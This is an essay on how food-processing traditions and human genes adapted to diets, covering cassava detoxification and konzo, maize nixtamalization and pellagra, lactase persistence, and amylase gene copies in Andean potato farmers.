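Whether this bread would eventually harm her family depends on what else they eat. The body needs sulphur from protein to convert cyanide into thiocyanate, which is less toxic. Many Amazonians get this protein from fish. McKey and colleagues suspect that diet helps explain the Amazonians' good health, because many African methods remove about as much cyanide as Amazonian ones, and foods from both continents still contain some. They found no studies of thiocyanate levels in South American cassava eaters, so the explanation remains uncertain. It is also uncertain whether the last two days of the recipe protect the Tukanoans.

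### Why the Tukanoans wait

Mercier and Morin agree that the recipe is useful and that one person would struggle to invent it. They dispute only that people need blind faith to keep following it. The laborious early steps have obvious benefits, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness. Those benefits don't explain the two days of standing, so Mercier and Morin emailed Dufour to ask whether standing affected the taste.

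Dufour replied that the delay improves fermentation, which gives the bread a more sourdough taste and a more bread-like texture. Tukanoans prefer both, and they often commented on how well a woman made her bread. Dufour described the last steps as "costly in time, but not effort".

Her answer weakens Henrich's argument from effort, because the laborious steps have benefits that anyone can notice. The same work also turns fresh cassava roots, which spoil soon after harvest, into flour or bread that keeps. In *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop*, Wilson and Dufour (2017) found that Tukanoan women choose among varieties mainly by the food they intend to make.

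Mercier and Morin concede that Tukanoans may leave the pulp to stand because everyone else does, and then come to like the taste. Mercier and Morin therefore propose giving people from various cultures both fermented and unfermented bread, to see whether they consistently prefer the fermented kind.

If outsiders preferred the sour bread, taste alone could explain why cooks wait. If they didn't, the preference would probably be learned, like a liking for chili. Even then, a Tukanoan woman who has learned to like sour bread has her own reason to wait, so she isn't acting against her judgement. Neither result would show whether the preference spread because families who waited were healthier and others copied them, as Henrich's theory suggests.

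### Konzo in Mozambique

Cassava reached Africa about 400 years ago. McKey and colleagues think that knowledge of how to process it probably did not arrive intact, and that poisoning may have been widespread at first. African farmers then developed their own methods, many as effective as those in the Amazon. Agbor-Egbe, Mbome and colleagues found that village cooks in Cameroon reduced cyanide from roughly 400–500 milligrams per kilogram to very low levels (*The effectiveness of cyanogen reduction during cassava processing into miondo*, 1995).

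People who eat poorly processed cassava can develop konzo, a sudden and permanent paralysis of the legs that mainly affects children and women of childbearing age. Researchers first linked it to cyanide from cassava after an epidemic in Mozambique in 1981, during a severe drought. Hans Rosling, then a district doctor there, described his investigation in *Factfulness*, in a passage that a reader quoted below Mercier and Morin's article. He wrote that everyone knew cassava needed three days of processing, and because everyone did it, nobody had ever heard of a poisoning. But that year the harvest was terrible and the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so poor farmers sold everything they had, came home hungry and ate unprocessed roots from the fields.

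Other families processed their cassava but cut short the sun-drying. The drought also made the plants more poisonous, since cassava produces more cyanogens when it lacks water. McKey and colleagues report that flour from markets in northern Mozambique contained about 40 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram in a normal year and 100 to 200 in a drought year. The World Health Organization's recommended limit is 10 milligrams per kilogram. The coast largely escaped the 1981 epidemic, probably because people there ate fish.

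Mercier replied to the reader that these symptoms seemed acute, so people could plausibly have known why they shouldn't eat raw cassava. But according to Rosling, people had followed the three-day rule without seeing what it prevented, which partly supports Henrich. They also broke the rule once they were hungry enough. McKey and colleagues conclude that poisoning in Africa results mostly from farmers' lack of choice, not lack of knowledge.

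### Shortcuts in Zaire

In the Bandundu region of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, women shortened the processing to sell more cassava. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling trace the change to 1975, when a new highway to Kinshasa made cassava a cash crop. Households had previously soaked the roots for four or five nights. Traders asked for only two or three, because well-soaked roots broke during transport, and women in a hurry for cash sometimes soaked them for just one.

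When the researchers interviewed women individually, 47 of 50 said they soaked roots for three nights before feeding them to their families. But according to group discussions, most families often ate the short-soaked roots meant for sale during the dry season. The women knew these caused headaches, dizziness and vomiting within hours, so they understood at least part of the danger.

Researchers found no konzo in the neighbouring region of Bas-Zaire. All 20 women interviewed there soaked roots for at least four nights, and nearly all judged whether the roots had soaked enough partly by counting a minimum number of nights. No woman in Bandundu mentioned such a rule. Bas-Zaire was also less poor, and cooks there could make their staple, a steamed cassava loaf, only from soft, well-soaked roots. Their taste for this loaf therefore protected them whether or not they thought about poison, which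 fits Mercier and Morin's view.

Banea and colleagues also asked two Bandundu women to make flour from roots of the most bitter local variety, using three shortcuts. The women dried some roots whole for four days. They pounded others into small pieces and dried them in the sun for a few hours. The table gives the average amounts left in the flour, in milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of dry weight.

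| Flour | Soaking | Moisture | Glucosides | Cyanohydrins | Hydrogen cyanide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dried whole | 1 night | 41% | 11 | 95 | 9 | 115 |
| Pounded, then dried | 1 night | 44% | 1 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Pounded, then dried | 2 nights | 17% | 179 | 3 | 3 | 185 |

The extra night of soaking left the pounded flour with about seven times as much cyanide. After two nights the roots were soft enough for the women to squeeze out most of the liquid, so the pieces dried quickly and the enzyme stopped working before it had broken down most of the linamarin. Pieces from the firmer roots stayed damp, which gave the enzyme more time. The figures may not be typical, because all the roots came from one harvest in one village. But the result surprised even the researchers, and a cook could hardly have predicted it. This is better evidence of causal opacity than the Tukanoan bread,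 because a sensible guess about which flour was safer would have been wrong.

Banea and colleagues' advice for Bandundu was to "stick to grandmother's methods." This advice works only where earlier generations grew bitter cassava, so it doesn't help where the crop is new.

### Treating the flour instead

Health workers have since introduced a remedy called the wetting method. Women mix the finished flour with water, spread it in a thin layer and leave it for a few hours. The water lets the remaining enzyme start working again, and the hydrogen cyanide evaporates.

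*Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* reports that the method has prevented konzo in 13 Congolese villages with nearly 10,000 people. Each project takes about nine months and costs about $16 per person. The need is much larger. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* describes Kahemba, a zone of Bandundu with about 250,000 people, where konzo reportedly affects up to 20 per cent of the inhabitants of some villages. At the same price, reaching everyone in Kahemba would cost about $4 million.

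The prevention study also relates konzo to diet in six villages:

K = 0.06T + 0.035M

K is the percentage of people with konzo, T the percentage of children with high thiocyanate in their urine, and M the percentage of people who are malnourished. In a village where T is 50 and M is 40, the equation gives a konzo rate of 4.4 per cent. The equation is based on only six villages, and it greatly overestimates konzo in one of them, which has a health centre and a secure water supply. Still, it is consistent with the evidence that cyanide does most harm to people who are short of protein.

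Uptake of the wetting method depends on whether people can see konzo. According to *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages*, between 68 and 94 per cent of households in the Congolese projects adopted the method, compared with only 30 to 40 per cent in two Mozambican villages and fewer in a third. Konzo occurs every year in the Congolese district of Kwango, whereas the Mozambican villages had few or no new cases while rainfall was normal. Low uptake in normal years is a problem because the Mozambicans will need the method most in the next drought, and the same problem applies to any tradition that people adopt for its visible benefits.

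In 2026 a member of Uganda's parliament said that people in Kibuku District had been falling ill for more than a month after eating cassava sold from trucks. Pulse Uganda's *Several hospitalised after eating ‘poisonous’ cassava in Kibuku* describes these as suspected poisonings. The cause may have been the cassava variety or contamination. If it was the variety, trade may again have played a part, since buyers may not know whether roots sold from a truck are bitter.

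### How much the users need to know

Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues found that Malawian farmers associate bitter roots with danger. But taste may be a better warning for some people than for others. Central Africans more often carry an old variant of a taste-receptor gene that makes them less sensitive to the taste of compounds such as linamarin. Geneticists have suggested that malaria favoured the variant, because small doses of cyanogens may give some protection against the parasite. McKey and colleagues ask whether carriers are now worse at detecting the poison left in cassava, which would be a mismatch, but nobody has shown this.

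Other users don't recognise the danger. McKey and colleagues cite a Nigerian survey in which more than 90 per cent of farmers and 70 per cent of food processors did not regard cassava or its products as toxic. People in the area make gari, a toasted flour, by a process that removes more cyanide than most. A tradition can therefore remove much of a danger that its users don't understand, although another study estimated that 9 per cent of Nigerians suffered from low-level cyanide poisoning.

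This doesn't show that the users copy blindly. People can make gari because they like it and because it keeps, without knowing that the process also makes it safer. To show blind copying, researchers would have to find a burdensome step that people maintain even though it brings no benefit they notice. The Tukanoans' two-day wait isn't a good example, because they enjoy the result.

The case for cultural adaptation is stronger. African farmers developed effective processing methods within about 400 years, or 20 generations. Under Lynch and Lande's model, with the values used earlier, genetic change would have closed less than 40 per cent of a gap in that time. Farmers also benefit from the poison. Bitter varieties yield well and resist pests, and women farmers in Africa told researchers that these varieties deter thieves, who can't eat the roots without processing them first.

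Processing has probably changed the plant as well, which makes it a form of niche construction. People who only boil the roots have to choose plants with little cyanide, while those who grate and press them can also grow toxic plants, which are better defended. One hypothesis is that Amazonians first processed sweet cassava to make food that would keep, and that bitter varieties evolved afterwards. Geneticists have not yet established which came first. If the hypothesis is right, the recipe began as a way to preserve food and only later served to remove poison.

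## Maize: what happened when the crop travelled without lime treatment

Unlike cassava, maize isn't poisonous, but people who eat little else can develop pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin (vitamin B3). It inflames the skin, causes diarrhoea and dementia, and can kill. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have long boiled maize with lime, which makes it more nourishing. Europeans adopted the crop but not the lime treatment, and people who depended on maize developed pellagra.

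### What the lime does

Food scientists call the technique nixtamalization. *Mycotoxins during the Processes of Nixtamalization and Tortilla Production* describes how a cook boils whole kernels in water made alkaline with lime (calcium hydroxide) or wood ash. She steeps them overnight, drains them, and rinses off the remaining lime and loosened hulls. She then grinds the kernels into a dough called masa, which she can flatten and bake as tortillas.

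When cooks treat maize with lime, they can see the kernels soften, the hulls come off and the dough hold together. According to FAO's *Processing of whole maize*, they use less lime and a shorter boil for freshly harvested maize than for old, dry maize.

The treatment also wastes grain. FAO's *Chemical changes* cites a 1958 study of rural housewives in which white maize lost 17 per cent of its solids when made into dough, and yellow maize 15 per cent. Some of this is hull, but a poor family might still resent losing about a sixth of its grain. The treatment also softens the kernels, which is a good reason to accept the loss if someone has to grind them by hand every day.

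The main nutritional benefit of lime treatment, the release of niacin, is invisible. Most of the niacin in cereals is bound to larger molecules, and people can absorb only about 25 to 30 per cent of these bound forms, according to *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1*. Alkali breaks the bonds, and *Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* cites measurements in which it freed between 8 and 65 per cent of the total niacin, so some treatments may do much more good than others.

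Lime also improves the balance of amino acids, the components of protein. The body can make niacin from one of them, tryptophan, which is scarce in maize. *Extrusion and nixtamalization conditions influence the magnitude of change in the nutrients* describes a dispute over which effect prevents pellagra. Some researchers concluded that the better balance of amino acids, rather than the release of niacin, explains the difference between raw and treated maize. Cooks could hardly have known why the treatment works if nutrition scientists disagree about it.

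Two further benefits are just as hard to see. The lime adds calcium, and the process reduces the toxins that moulds leave in grain.

A cook who uses lime to soften her dough therefore protects her family without intending to. She doesn't need the faith in the recipe that Henrich thought Amazonian cassava cooks needed, because she gets softer dough the same day. But if she finds an easier way to grind maize, she has no obvious reason to keep using lime.

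### Did reliance on maize require the treatment?

Katz, Hediger and Valleroy (1974), in *Traditional Maize Processing Techniques in the New World*, compared indigenous societies across the Americas and found that those that grew and ate the most maize generally treated it with alkali, while those that ate little often did not. They argued that societies could not have depended so heavily on maize without this treatment, because their people would have been malnourished.

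We would expect this pattern if the treatment protected people from malnutrition. But convenience alone could also produce it, because a household that grinds maize every day benefits more from softer kernels than one that eats it occasionally.

A second weakness is that related societies are not independent cases. The Victorian scientist Francis Galton pointed out that customs with a common source are copies of one original. Bromham, Hua and colleagues (2018), in *Parasites and politics*, add that neighbouring societies also share climates, crops and many other features. A custom may therefore seem linked to a feature of the environment only because related or neighbouring societies share both.

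Suppose 20 of 40 societies rely on maize, and exactly those 20 use alkali. If each society had chosen its cooking methods independently, this match would arise by chance about once in 138 billion times. But suppose the 40 societies descend from four ancestral peoples, ten from each, and have kept their ancestors' habits. Then there are only four independent cases, and the match would arise by chance one time in six.

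Researchers can correct for this by estimating how similar relatives and neighbours would be anyway, then testing whether the two traits are linked more closely than that. Bromham and colleagues tested claims that parasites had shaped human societies this way. In data from 50 countries, the supposed links between parasites and authoritarianism, democracy and sexual attitudes became weak or disappeared.

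Johnson and Marston (2019) showed that maize treated in the traditional Mesoamerican way contains radial structures of starch unlike those that other cooking methods produce. If archaeologists found these structures at enough sites, they could learn whether people began using alkali before or after they came to depend on maize. If alkali came first, people may have used it to soften the kernels, which only later allowed them to live on maize safely.

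### A warning from spices

Research on spices shows how persuasive an uncorrected comparison can be. Boyd and colleagues think chili protected people from food-borne disease. Their example fits a wider theory that hot countries use more spices because meat spoils faster there. Billing and Sherman (1998), in *Antimicrobial Functions of Spices*, tested this theory on 4,578 meat recipes from 36 countries, with average temperatures from 2.8 °C in Norway to 27.6 °C in Thailand. Recipes from hotter countries contained more spices, and more of the spices that best inhibit bacteria.

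Billing and Sherman also considered whether people use spices to disguise spoiled food or to cool themselves by sweating, and found little support for either idea. However, they counted a spice whenever a recipe included it, regardless of the amount, and combined these counts with laboratory tests that used concentrations as high as 10 per cent. A pinch of spice in a stew might affect bacteria much less than the concentrations tested.

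*There is little evidence that spicy food in hot countries is an adaptation* (Bromham, Skeels and colleagues, 2021) examined 33,750 recipes from 70 cuisines. Hotter countries again had spicier food, but the link was no stronger than expected from the relatedness and proximity of the cuisines. For example, Scandinavian cuisines share a heritage and a cold climate, so they are not independent evidence that cold makes food bland.

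Spice use was correlated with food-borne illness, as the theory predicts. But *Why do hot countries have spicy food?*, an account of the study, explains that it was also correlated with mosquito-borne disease and deaths in car accidents. National income and life expectancy predicted spice use better than temperature or infection did. Poorer countries tend to have spicier food, more infections and more dangerous roads, so any two of these will be correlated.

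The researchers ran two more specific tests. Vinegar and alcohol also inhibit microbes, but cooks did not use them more where infection was more common. Meat and seafood dishes contained more spices than other dishes, but they also contained more ingredients of every kind. The spiciness of meat dishes did not seem to depend on the level of food-borne illness.

The study removes most of the support that the comparison between countries gave to the theory, and it makes chili a less convincing example of cultural adaptation. It does not show that spices are useless against bacteria. The correction could also hide a real adaptation if one ancestral people adopted spices because they prevented illness and its descendants kept the habit, since a single such case would look the same as a coincidence.

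Chemists can measure what lime does to maize, and millions of people later lived on maize without it, so the case for lime treatment doesn't depend on comparing cultures.

### Maize without lime in Europe

Farmers were growing maize in Seville by 1498, according to *Maize as a Food*. Europeans probably adopted the crop without the lime treatment because they already had mills for grinding dry grain and so had little reason to soften the kernels. They could see that lime improved the dough, but they didn't need the improvement, and nobody knew then that lime also made the niacin in maize available to the body.

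*Traditional Foods From Maize (Zea mays L.) in Europe* dates the first known description of pellagra, by the Spanish physician Gaspar Casal, to 1763. The disease spread from Spain to Italy, France, central Europe, Romania and Turkey. In 1810 the Italian Giovanni Battista Marzari suggested that it came from a dietary deficiency connected with maize. He was right, but other physicians blamed spoiled maize or an infection.

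Europe is an imperfect test of lime treatment because the rest of the diet differed too. In the Americas, many people ate beans and squash with their maize, which made up for much of what it lacked, while the Europeans who fell ill were mostly too poor to eat much besides maize. Milk, meat or eggs could have protected them even without lime treatment.

### Pellagra in the American South

In 1902 a Georgia farmer told an Atlanta doctor that he had been ill every spring for 15 years. American Heritage's *Forgotten Plague* reports that the doctor recognised pellagra and advised him to move somewhere cooler and avoid rotten corn. Six years later James Babcock, head of South Carolina's insane asylum, travelled to Italy and confirmed that his patients had the same disease as pellagra patients there, according to Hektoen International. By 1912 South Carolina alone had reported 30,000 cases, according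 to Discover magazine.

At least 100,000 people in the American South died of pellagra between 1900 and 1940. *Epidemiologists Explain Pellagra* (Marks 2003) reports that half of the victims were African-American and more than two-thirds were women, and that researchers at the time paid little attention to either fact.

Poor southerners lived mainly on cornmeal, salt pork and molasses. *The Rise and Fall of Pellagra in the American South* (Clay, Schmick and Troesken, 2017) uses a survey from 1935–36 to compare southern diets with those elsewhere. Rural southern households used about 1.4 pounds of cornmeal and grits per person each week, while households outside the South used almost none. Rural southerners also drank about a fifth as much bottled milk.

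The South had not entirely lost the alkali treatment. Hominy grits made with lime or another alkali contain more niacin than ordinary cornmeal. But the rural families in the survey used 16 times as much cornmeal as grits, so even alkali-treated grits would have given them little protection.

Cotton made the diet worse. Many farmers were in debt and planted cotton because it promised more money than food crops. South Carolina's population tripled between 1850 and 1935, but its food production barely changed, and the state had to import much of what its people ate. Mill workers bought cornmeal shipped by rail from the Midwest. In six mill towns, nearly 60 per cent of residents ate this meal every day, compared with only 12 per cent for local meal.

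Midwestern millers had begun removing the germ, the oily part of the kernel, with a machine patented in 1900 and 1901. Meal that contains the germ doesn't keep well because of its fat, according to *Processing maize flour and corn meal food products*. Removing the germ made the meal keep longer but also removed much of the niacin, which illustrates Yong and colleagues' claim that solving one problem can create another. However, degerming cannot have started pellagra, because a Georgia farmer's symptoms began in about 1887.

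### Goldberger's experiments

In 1914 the US Public Health Service put the physician Joseph Goldberger in charge of its work on pellagra. He noticed that the disease was common among the inmates of asylums and orphanages but not among the staff, which is hard to explain if it is infectious. He added milk, eggs, meat and beans to the diet at two Mississippi orphanages, and pellagra almost disappeared there.

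Goldberger then tried to cause the disease. In 1915, convicts on a Mississippi prison farm agreed to eat a diet of mainly refined maize, wheat and rice in exchange for pardons. Six of the 11 men who completed the experiment developed pellagra within months. To answer colleagues who still believed pellagra was infectious, Goldberger, his wife and several other volunteers exposed themselves to patients' blood and excreta, and none of them caught it.

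The prison study would be unethical to repeat today, and its sample of 11 men was small. But together the experiments were strong evidence that diet caused the disease, because a better diet prevented it and a worse one produced it. Goldberger and the economist Edgar Sydenstricker later studied mill villages in South Carolina and argued that the underlying cause was an economy devoted to cotton.

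The epidemic continued after Goldberger identified diet as the cause. It peaked in 1928, 13 years after the prison experiment, with about 230,000 cases and more than 7,000 deaths a year. Some doctors rejected his explanation, and many patients could not afford milk and meat.

Pellagra is a problem for the theory that people improve their lives by copying whoever is doing well. It takes only about six months to develop, and a better diet usually cures it within a few more months, so its harm was far easier to notice than that of smoking. Poor families could also see that richer neighbours stayed healthy, but they could not afford the same diet, just as hungry families in Mozambique could not wait for their cassava to detoxify.

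### What an insect revealed about cotton

The boll weevil, a beetle that feeds on cotton, reached South Carolina in 1917 and had spread through the cotton counties of both Carolinas by 1922. It made farmers there poorer but also led them to plant more food, which allowed Clay and colleagues to separate the effect of local food from that of income. They compared pellagra deaths in 141 counties before and after the weevil arrived.

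Their estimates, which allow for differences in malaria and urbanisation, imply that deaths fell by about 18 per cent in counties with less cotton and by about 37 per cent in those with the most. (The working paper says the fall was 31 per cent greater in the second group, but its coefficient of −0.267 on a logarithmic scale implies 23 per cent.) Death rates from typhoid, tuberculosis, measles and pneumonia did not fall significantly, so the fall was not simply part of a general improvement in health.

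Much of the harm from poverty therefore came from the kind of food people could get. Farmers who had lost income could still be better nourished if they and their neighbours grew sweet potatoes, peanuts and their own maize. Pellagra increased again in the late 1920s as cotton recovered, then fell when the Depression reduced cotton acreage.

### Who supplied the remedy

In 1937 the biochemist Conrad Elvehjem showed that niacin cured black tongue, a disease of dogs that researchers had long linked to pellagra. Doctors could now treat patients with the vitamin itself, and some bakers began adding vitamin-rich yeast to bread in 1938. Between 1942 and 1949, 28 states passed laws that required manufacturers to enrich staple foods. South Carolina's law covered bread and flour at first, and cornmeal and grits from 1943. By the 1950s pellagra had almost disappeared from the United States.

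Clay and colleagues estimate that in the counties with the most pellagra, the death rate fell by about 16 per cent after the discovery of niacin and by about 11 per cent after a fortification law, a combined fall of only about 25 per cent. Their method excludes any decline that occurred in every county at once, so it may miss much of the benefit. It also can't fully rule out other changes that helped poor cotton counties most, such as higher wages during the Second World War. Fortification probably did much to keep the disease from returning, but it was probably not the only cause of its decline.

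After pellagra was diagnosed in Georgia in 1902, it took 13 years to show that diet could prevent the disease, 35 to find the vitamin responsible, and at least 40 to require that vitamin in food. Counting from Casal's description, finding the vitamin took 174 years, or nearly nine generations. This was faster than most genetic change, but more than 100,000 southerners died before the remedy reached everyone.

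Scientists identified the missing nutrient, and laws then required it to be added to food that poor people already bought. Lime treatment had prevented the deficiency centuries earlier, but only where people practised it. Laland and Brown can fairly count fortification as an example of people repairing the harm they cause. But fortification required laboratories, governments and large mills, and it protected people who still didn't know what had been wrong with their food.

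Pellagra still occurs in sub-Saharan Africa among people who live mostly on maize. Fortified meal may not reach families who grind their own grain, but they could treat it with lime. *Developing an Acceptable Nixtamalised Maize Product for South African Consumers* points out that anyone with whole dried maize and basic kitchen utensils can do this, although the method is little known in Africa. People would also have to like the result, which differs in flavour and texture from ordinary maize meal.

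## Milk and starch: how fast genes follow a self-made diet

Cooks process cassava and maize to make them suit the human body. With milk and starch, human genes have also changed, and geneticists can estimate how long this took. People kept cattle and planted potatoes, and selection then favoured genes that helped them live on the milk and starch these provided.

### How adults came to digest milk

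Milk contains a sugar called lactose, which people can absorb only after the enzyme lactase splits it into glucose and galactose. Mammals normally make less lactase after weaning (Krüttli, Bouwman and colleagues, 2014, *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele*). If an adult without the enzyme drinks milk, the lactose reaches the large intestine undigested. There it draws in water and feeds bacteria, and this can cause pain, wind and diarrhoea.

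Some people keep producing lactase all their lives, a trait known as lactase persistence. In Europe the usual cause is a change to a single letter of DNA, called −13910*T. It lies about 14,000 letters from the lactase gene, inside a neighbouring gene, and keeps the body from reducing lactase production. A person needs to inherit it from only one parent to have the trait.

Krüttli and colleagues list four other variants in the same stretch of DNA that are associated with lactase persistence in Arab and African populations. Stock and Wells (2023), in *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans*, regard them as separate responses to drinking fresh milk. These variants are better evidence than the comparisons of maize and spices, where related societies may have kept an ancestral custom. Different mutations cannot have been inherited from a single original, so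 the herding peoples who carry them are independent cases.

A rival hypothesis reverses cause and effect. It holds that the variant was already common in some populations by chance, and that only those populations took up dairying. Krüttli and colleagues collected results from ancient skeletons that count against this:

| Date | Place | People tested | With lactase persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
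| 5500–5000 BC | Eastern Europe | 8 | 0% |
| 5000 BC | Spain | 7 | 0% |
| 3000 BC | France | 26 | 0% |
| 3000–2500 BC | Basque Country | 26 | 27% |
| 2800–2200 BC | Scandinavia | 10 | 10% |
| AD 900–1000 | Hungary, conquerors from the east | 13 | 0% |
| AD 900–1000 | Hungary, local commoners | 9 | 33% |
| AD 950–1200 | Dalheim, Germany | 18 | 72% |

Europeans probably milked their animals from about 5000 BC, when farming was new to much of the continent. Yet Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) report in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that the lactase persistence variant was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe. Dairying therefore came first, by at least 2,000 years in most of the places tested.

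The Basque result is the exception. Five of the seven lactase-persistent people had two copies of the variant and two had one, whereas in a population that married freely, most would have had one. The dead may have come from separate groups, or damaged DNA may have hidden some of the copies.

The Dalheim skeletons come from a village cemetery that went out of use before the Black Death. Thirteen of the 18 people (72 per cent) were lactase persistent, close to the 71 to 80 per cent found in Germany and Austria today. With so few people, the true share in the village could have been anywhere from just under half to about 90 per cent. Even the lower figure would be far above the shares found in early farming villages in central Europe, so Krüttli and colleagues place most of the rise in lactase persistence between 3000 BC and AD 1200.

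The variant made up 5 per cent of the gene copies in the Scandinavian sample and 50 per cent at Dalheim. For selection to produce that increase in one population over 4,200 years, or 210 generations of 20 years, carriers would have needed an advantage of about 1.9 per cent per generation. This is only a rough estimate, because the samples come from different places and migrants may have brought the variant with them.

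### Why persistence was an advantage

Krüttli and colleagues estimate that a prehistoric cow gave 150 to 250 kilograms of milk a year beyond what her calf needed. This milk contained almost as many calories as her meat, and her owners could milk her again the next year. One might therefore expect lactase persistence to have spread fastest where people used the most milk.

Evershed and colleagues tested this in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022). They compared the rise of persistence with indicators of ancient milk use, famine and exposure to disease, and found that milk use predicted selection poorly, while famine and disease predicted it better. In *Increased calorie gain from lactose digestion could contribute to selection*, Curtis (2023) gives two more reasons to doubt the simple explanation: Evershed and colleagues found no link between the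 variant and milk consumption in a modern group of people, and most adults without persistence can drink milk comfortably.

Evershed and colleagues proposed that lactose was dangerous mainly during famines and epidemics. The diarrhoea it can cause is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill someone who is starving or already has an infection. If a famine or epidemic struck one generation in five, and killed an extra 10 per cent of the people who could not digest lactose, persistence would give an average survival advantage of about 2 per cent per generation, which is close to the strength of selection estimated from skeletons.

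Curtis thinks the discussion has focused too much on symptoms. A litre of modern cow's milk has about 297 calories from fat, 212 from lactose and 128 from protein. Counting only fat and lactose as fuel, he calculates that a lactase-persistent person gets up to 70 per cent more energy from the same milk than a non-persistent person. He accepts that the gain might be only half as large if bacteria in the colon turn undigested lactose into something the body can absorb.

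The 70 per cent figure overstates the gain, because a hungry body also burns protein. With protein included, the gain is 50 per cent, or about 20 per cent if bacteria recover half the energy in the lactose. That would still matter to someone short of food. But Curtis's explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that prompted it, because if extra calories were always valuable, selection should have been strongest where people drank the most milk. His explanation fits the evidence only if the calories mattered mainly during famine or illness, which he suggests may have been the case. The two explanations are then more similar than they first appear, since in both, lactase persistence is valuable mainly in a crisis.

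Stock and Wells note that lactase persistence is common in the far north, at high altitude and in drought-prone places, where crops often fail but animals can turn grass into food. They also suggest that milk helped girls mature earlier or grow wider birth canals, which would have raised fitness directly. In central and northern Europe, people became taller at about the time persistence spread. Stock and Wells treat the benefits of this growth as hypotheses, and they caution that today's link between milk and height may partly reflect differences in wealth and health care.

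### Cheese and yoghurt in place of a gene

Early farmers could use milk without lactase because they could remove much of the lactose first. Bacteria consume some of it when milk turns to yoghurt, and cheese-makers drain off more with the whey. *The Interrelationships between Lactose Intolerance and the Modern Dairy Industry* suggests that cheese-making probably began by accident, when people stored milk in the stomach of a calf or lamb and the enzymes left in the stomach curdled the milk.

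The physical evidence of milk processing is early but patchy. *4000 years of human dietary evolution in central Germany* describes food residues on strainers from Polish farming villages dating from roughly 5400 to 4800 BC. But at four German sites of about the same age, only one of 87 vessels showed signs of milk processing. Milk vessels may not have survived, or other foods may have masked the traces.

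Herders in Mongolia and other parts of Central Asia still rely on this solution. Milk supplies much of their food, mostly as yoghurt, dried curds and fermented mare's milk, although most adults there do not produce lactase. Their practice is counteractive niche construction, because it cancels part of a selection pressure that herding created. It is also a cultural adaptation, since a family can learn to make yoghurt in a season. The relief from stomach pain is easy to notice, unlike the benefits of treating maize with lime.

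Cheese is an imperfect substitute for lactase persistence, however, because making it wastes energy. By Curtis's figures, lactose holds a third of the energy in milk, and a cheese-maker who throws away the whey loses most of that third. If persistence spread because lactose made sick or starving people worse, cheese should have removed most of the selection pressure. But if it spread because lactose is food, people who could digest fresh milk or whey would still have had an advantage.

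Stock and Wells add that milk ferments more slowly in the cold. This may help explain why lactase persistence is most common in northern Europe, where fermentation worked least well as a remedy. The pattern fits Laland and Brown's expectation that genes respond where people cannot solve a problem by other means. But northern Europeans also made cheese, so a partial remedy evidently did not stop selection.

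### Extra copies of a starch gene

Starch is a long chain of sugar units, which the body breaks up with amylase, an enzyme in saliva and pancreatic juice. The gene for salivary amylase is *AMY1*, and people have between 2 and 17 copies of it (Yilmaz, Karageorgiou and colleagues, *Reconstruction of the human amylase locus reveals ancient duplications seeding modern-day variation*). More copies generally mean more amylase in the saliva.

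In 2007 George Perry and colleagues compared populations with different diets. *Murine Salivary Amylase Protects Against Streptococcus mutans-Induced Caries* reports that they found populations that ate more starch had more copies of the salivary amylase gene on average, and farming societies had more than hunter-gatherers. Many biologists concluded that farming had caused the extra copies.

Yilmaz and colleagues (2024) dated the first duplication of *AMY1* to about 800,000 years ago, much earlier than previous estimates. The gene's copies are nearly identical, so ordinary methods, which read DNA in short fragments, cannot show where each fragment belongs. Yilmaz and colleagues read much longer stretches of DNA from 98 people and estimated the date from the differences between copies. Hunter-gatherers already varied widely in copy number 45,000 years ago, more than 30,000 years before anyone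 farmed.

The date is uncertain. *Selective sweep on human amylase genes postdates the split with Neanderthals* argued that multiple copies became the norm only after the human lineage separated from the Neanderthals, but Yilmaz and colleagues later found duplications in some Neanderthals. *Effects of salivary amylase gene copy number on metabolic health*, a review, gives a range of 800,000 to 200,000 years ago. All these dates are far older than agriculture.

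Farming may have given an advantage to people who already had many copies of *AMY1*, even though it did not create the variation. Yilmaz and colleagues found that versions of the chromosome with more than three copies of the gene became significantly more frequent among European farmers over the past 4,000 years. Perry's pattern can therefore be right even if the usual explanation of it was wrong.

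This difference between milk and starch affected how quickly each population could respond. The lactase variant was rare or absent among early European farmers, so selection had almost no variation to act on when dairying began. The first potato farmers probably already differed from one another in how many copies of *AMY1* they carried.

### Potato farmers in the Andes

The strongest evidence that a starchy crop changed human genes comes from Peru. In *Rapid adaptive increase of amylase gene copy number in Indigenous Andeans*, Scheer, Landau and colleagues (2026) compared the number of *AMY1* copies in 3,723 people from 85 populations. They included 81 Quechua speakers from the Peruvian Andes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Potatoes Didn’t Just Feed Ancient Indigenous Communities in the Andes*. The Quechua speakers averaged about 10 copies, the most of any population studied, compared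 with a world average of seven. About 60 per cent had 10 or more.

Scheer and colleagues found signs of selection in the DNA around the gene, on a version of the chromosome that carries at least five copies of the gene. This version began to spread in the Andes about 10,000 years ago. They estimate that it gave carriers a 1.24 per cent advantage in survival or reproduction per generation (a selection coefficient of 0.0124). Omer Gokcumen, one of the senior researchers, called this "insanely high" in an interview for Live Science's *Thanks to natural selection, Indigenous Andeans may digest potatoes better than anyone*.

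Disease, famine and violence killed a large part of the Indigenous population after Europeans arrived. When few people survive, gene frequencies can change a great deal by chance, so the collapse might have left Andeans with many copies of the gene even if the extra copies gave no advantage. Researchers ruled this out by using very long DNA reads and data from related populations to show that the high-copy version had become more common several thousand years before contact (University at Buffalo, 2026).

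They also compared the Quechua speakers with the Maya of Mexico, who share part of their ancestry but have no tradition of growing potatoes. The Maya average six copies. The researchers see this difference as a major reason to link the Quechua speakers' extra copies to potatoes.

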